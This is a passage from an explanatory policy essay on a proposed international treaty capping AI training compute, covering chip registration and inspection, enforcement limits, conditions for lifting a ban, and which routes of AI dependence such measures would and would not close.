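The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted such an agreement. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many. Members would register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, keep the chips where inspectors can visit, and monitor their use. Chip factories would report their output so that inspectors could look for missing chips.

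An unregistered group of chips small enough to be legal couldn't break the cap of 10²⁴ operations quickly, and a group large enough to break it in a few days would be hard to hide. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory, but might manage 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the cap, while 10,000 would need three days.

A fixed cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 1,000 times the cap today would fit under it in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Governments would find this ban much harder to enforce than the cap, because a few people can do some of the research on ordinary computers. Inspectors would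 have to rely more on interviews, intelligence services and whistleblowers, and a country could still cheat, much as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

The agreement would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk, but it leaves open who decides when that is. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence proposes lifting a ban only once scientists broadly agree that development is safe and the public strongly supports it. Countries can disagree about such conditions even when they agree about the original danger. U.S. airlines resumed flights with the 737 MAX in December 2020, but Chinese airlines waited until January 2023. That difference did little harm, but if each country could decide for itself when to resume training frontier AI, the least cautious one would gain a lead, so members would need to decide together.

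Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A serious accident could change that, as the second 737 MAX crash changed regulators' minds within days. But China would give up far more by joining a halt to AI training than it did by grounding one aircraft.

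### Which leaks would remain

The forms of pressure reach different routes of leakage:

| Route | Chip export controls | The data-centre bill's export ban | A treaty that caps training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents use a foreign provider | Limit how many customers it can serve | Limits this in more countries | Leaves existing models in use |
| Residents run published weights | Little effect on people who have the hardware | Little effect on people who have the hardware | Prevents stronger models, but can't recall old ones |
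| Developers move abroad | Help only if they cover American companies | Blocks moves to countries that fail its test | Blocks moves within member countries |
| Foreign rivals train better models | Slow them down | Slows them down | Stops them if members comply |

Even a successful treaty on AI training would not stop users from switching to foreign providers during a suspension meant to reduce everyday dependence on AI. Members could keep running the models they already had, so a hospital that lost its American system could still buy access to a Chinese one. Preventing that would take a separate agreement on use, or a domestic order that bars AI from specific tasks regardless of provider.

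Published models would be outside the treaty's control because people already have copies of the weights. A server with eight H200 chips has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, more than enough for GLM-5.2's 744 gigabytes. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so this server would count as roughly eight H100s, half the number at which Scher and colleagues would require registration. A company that bought one before the treaty could run GLM-5.2 without a visit from an inspector. Governments could lower the registration threshold, but they would then have to keep track of ordinary office servers.

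A cap on training can stop this leak from getting worse. Without one, the relative hazard rises as open models catch up with the suspended one. If the cap held, developers couldn't train stronger models to publish, although users could still improve the old ones a little with further training and better software. The treaty can keep the ability to take over computers across the internet out of open weights only if it takes effect before anyone publishes a model that can do this. After that, people would have copies on their own hard drives, and closing every large data centre in the world wouldn't remove them.
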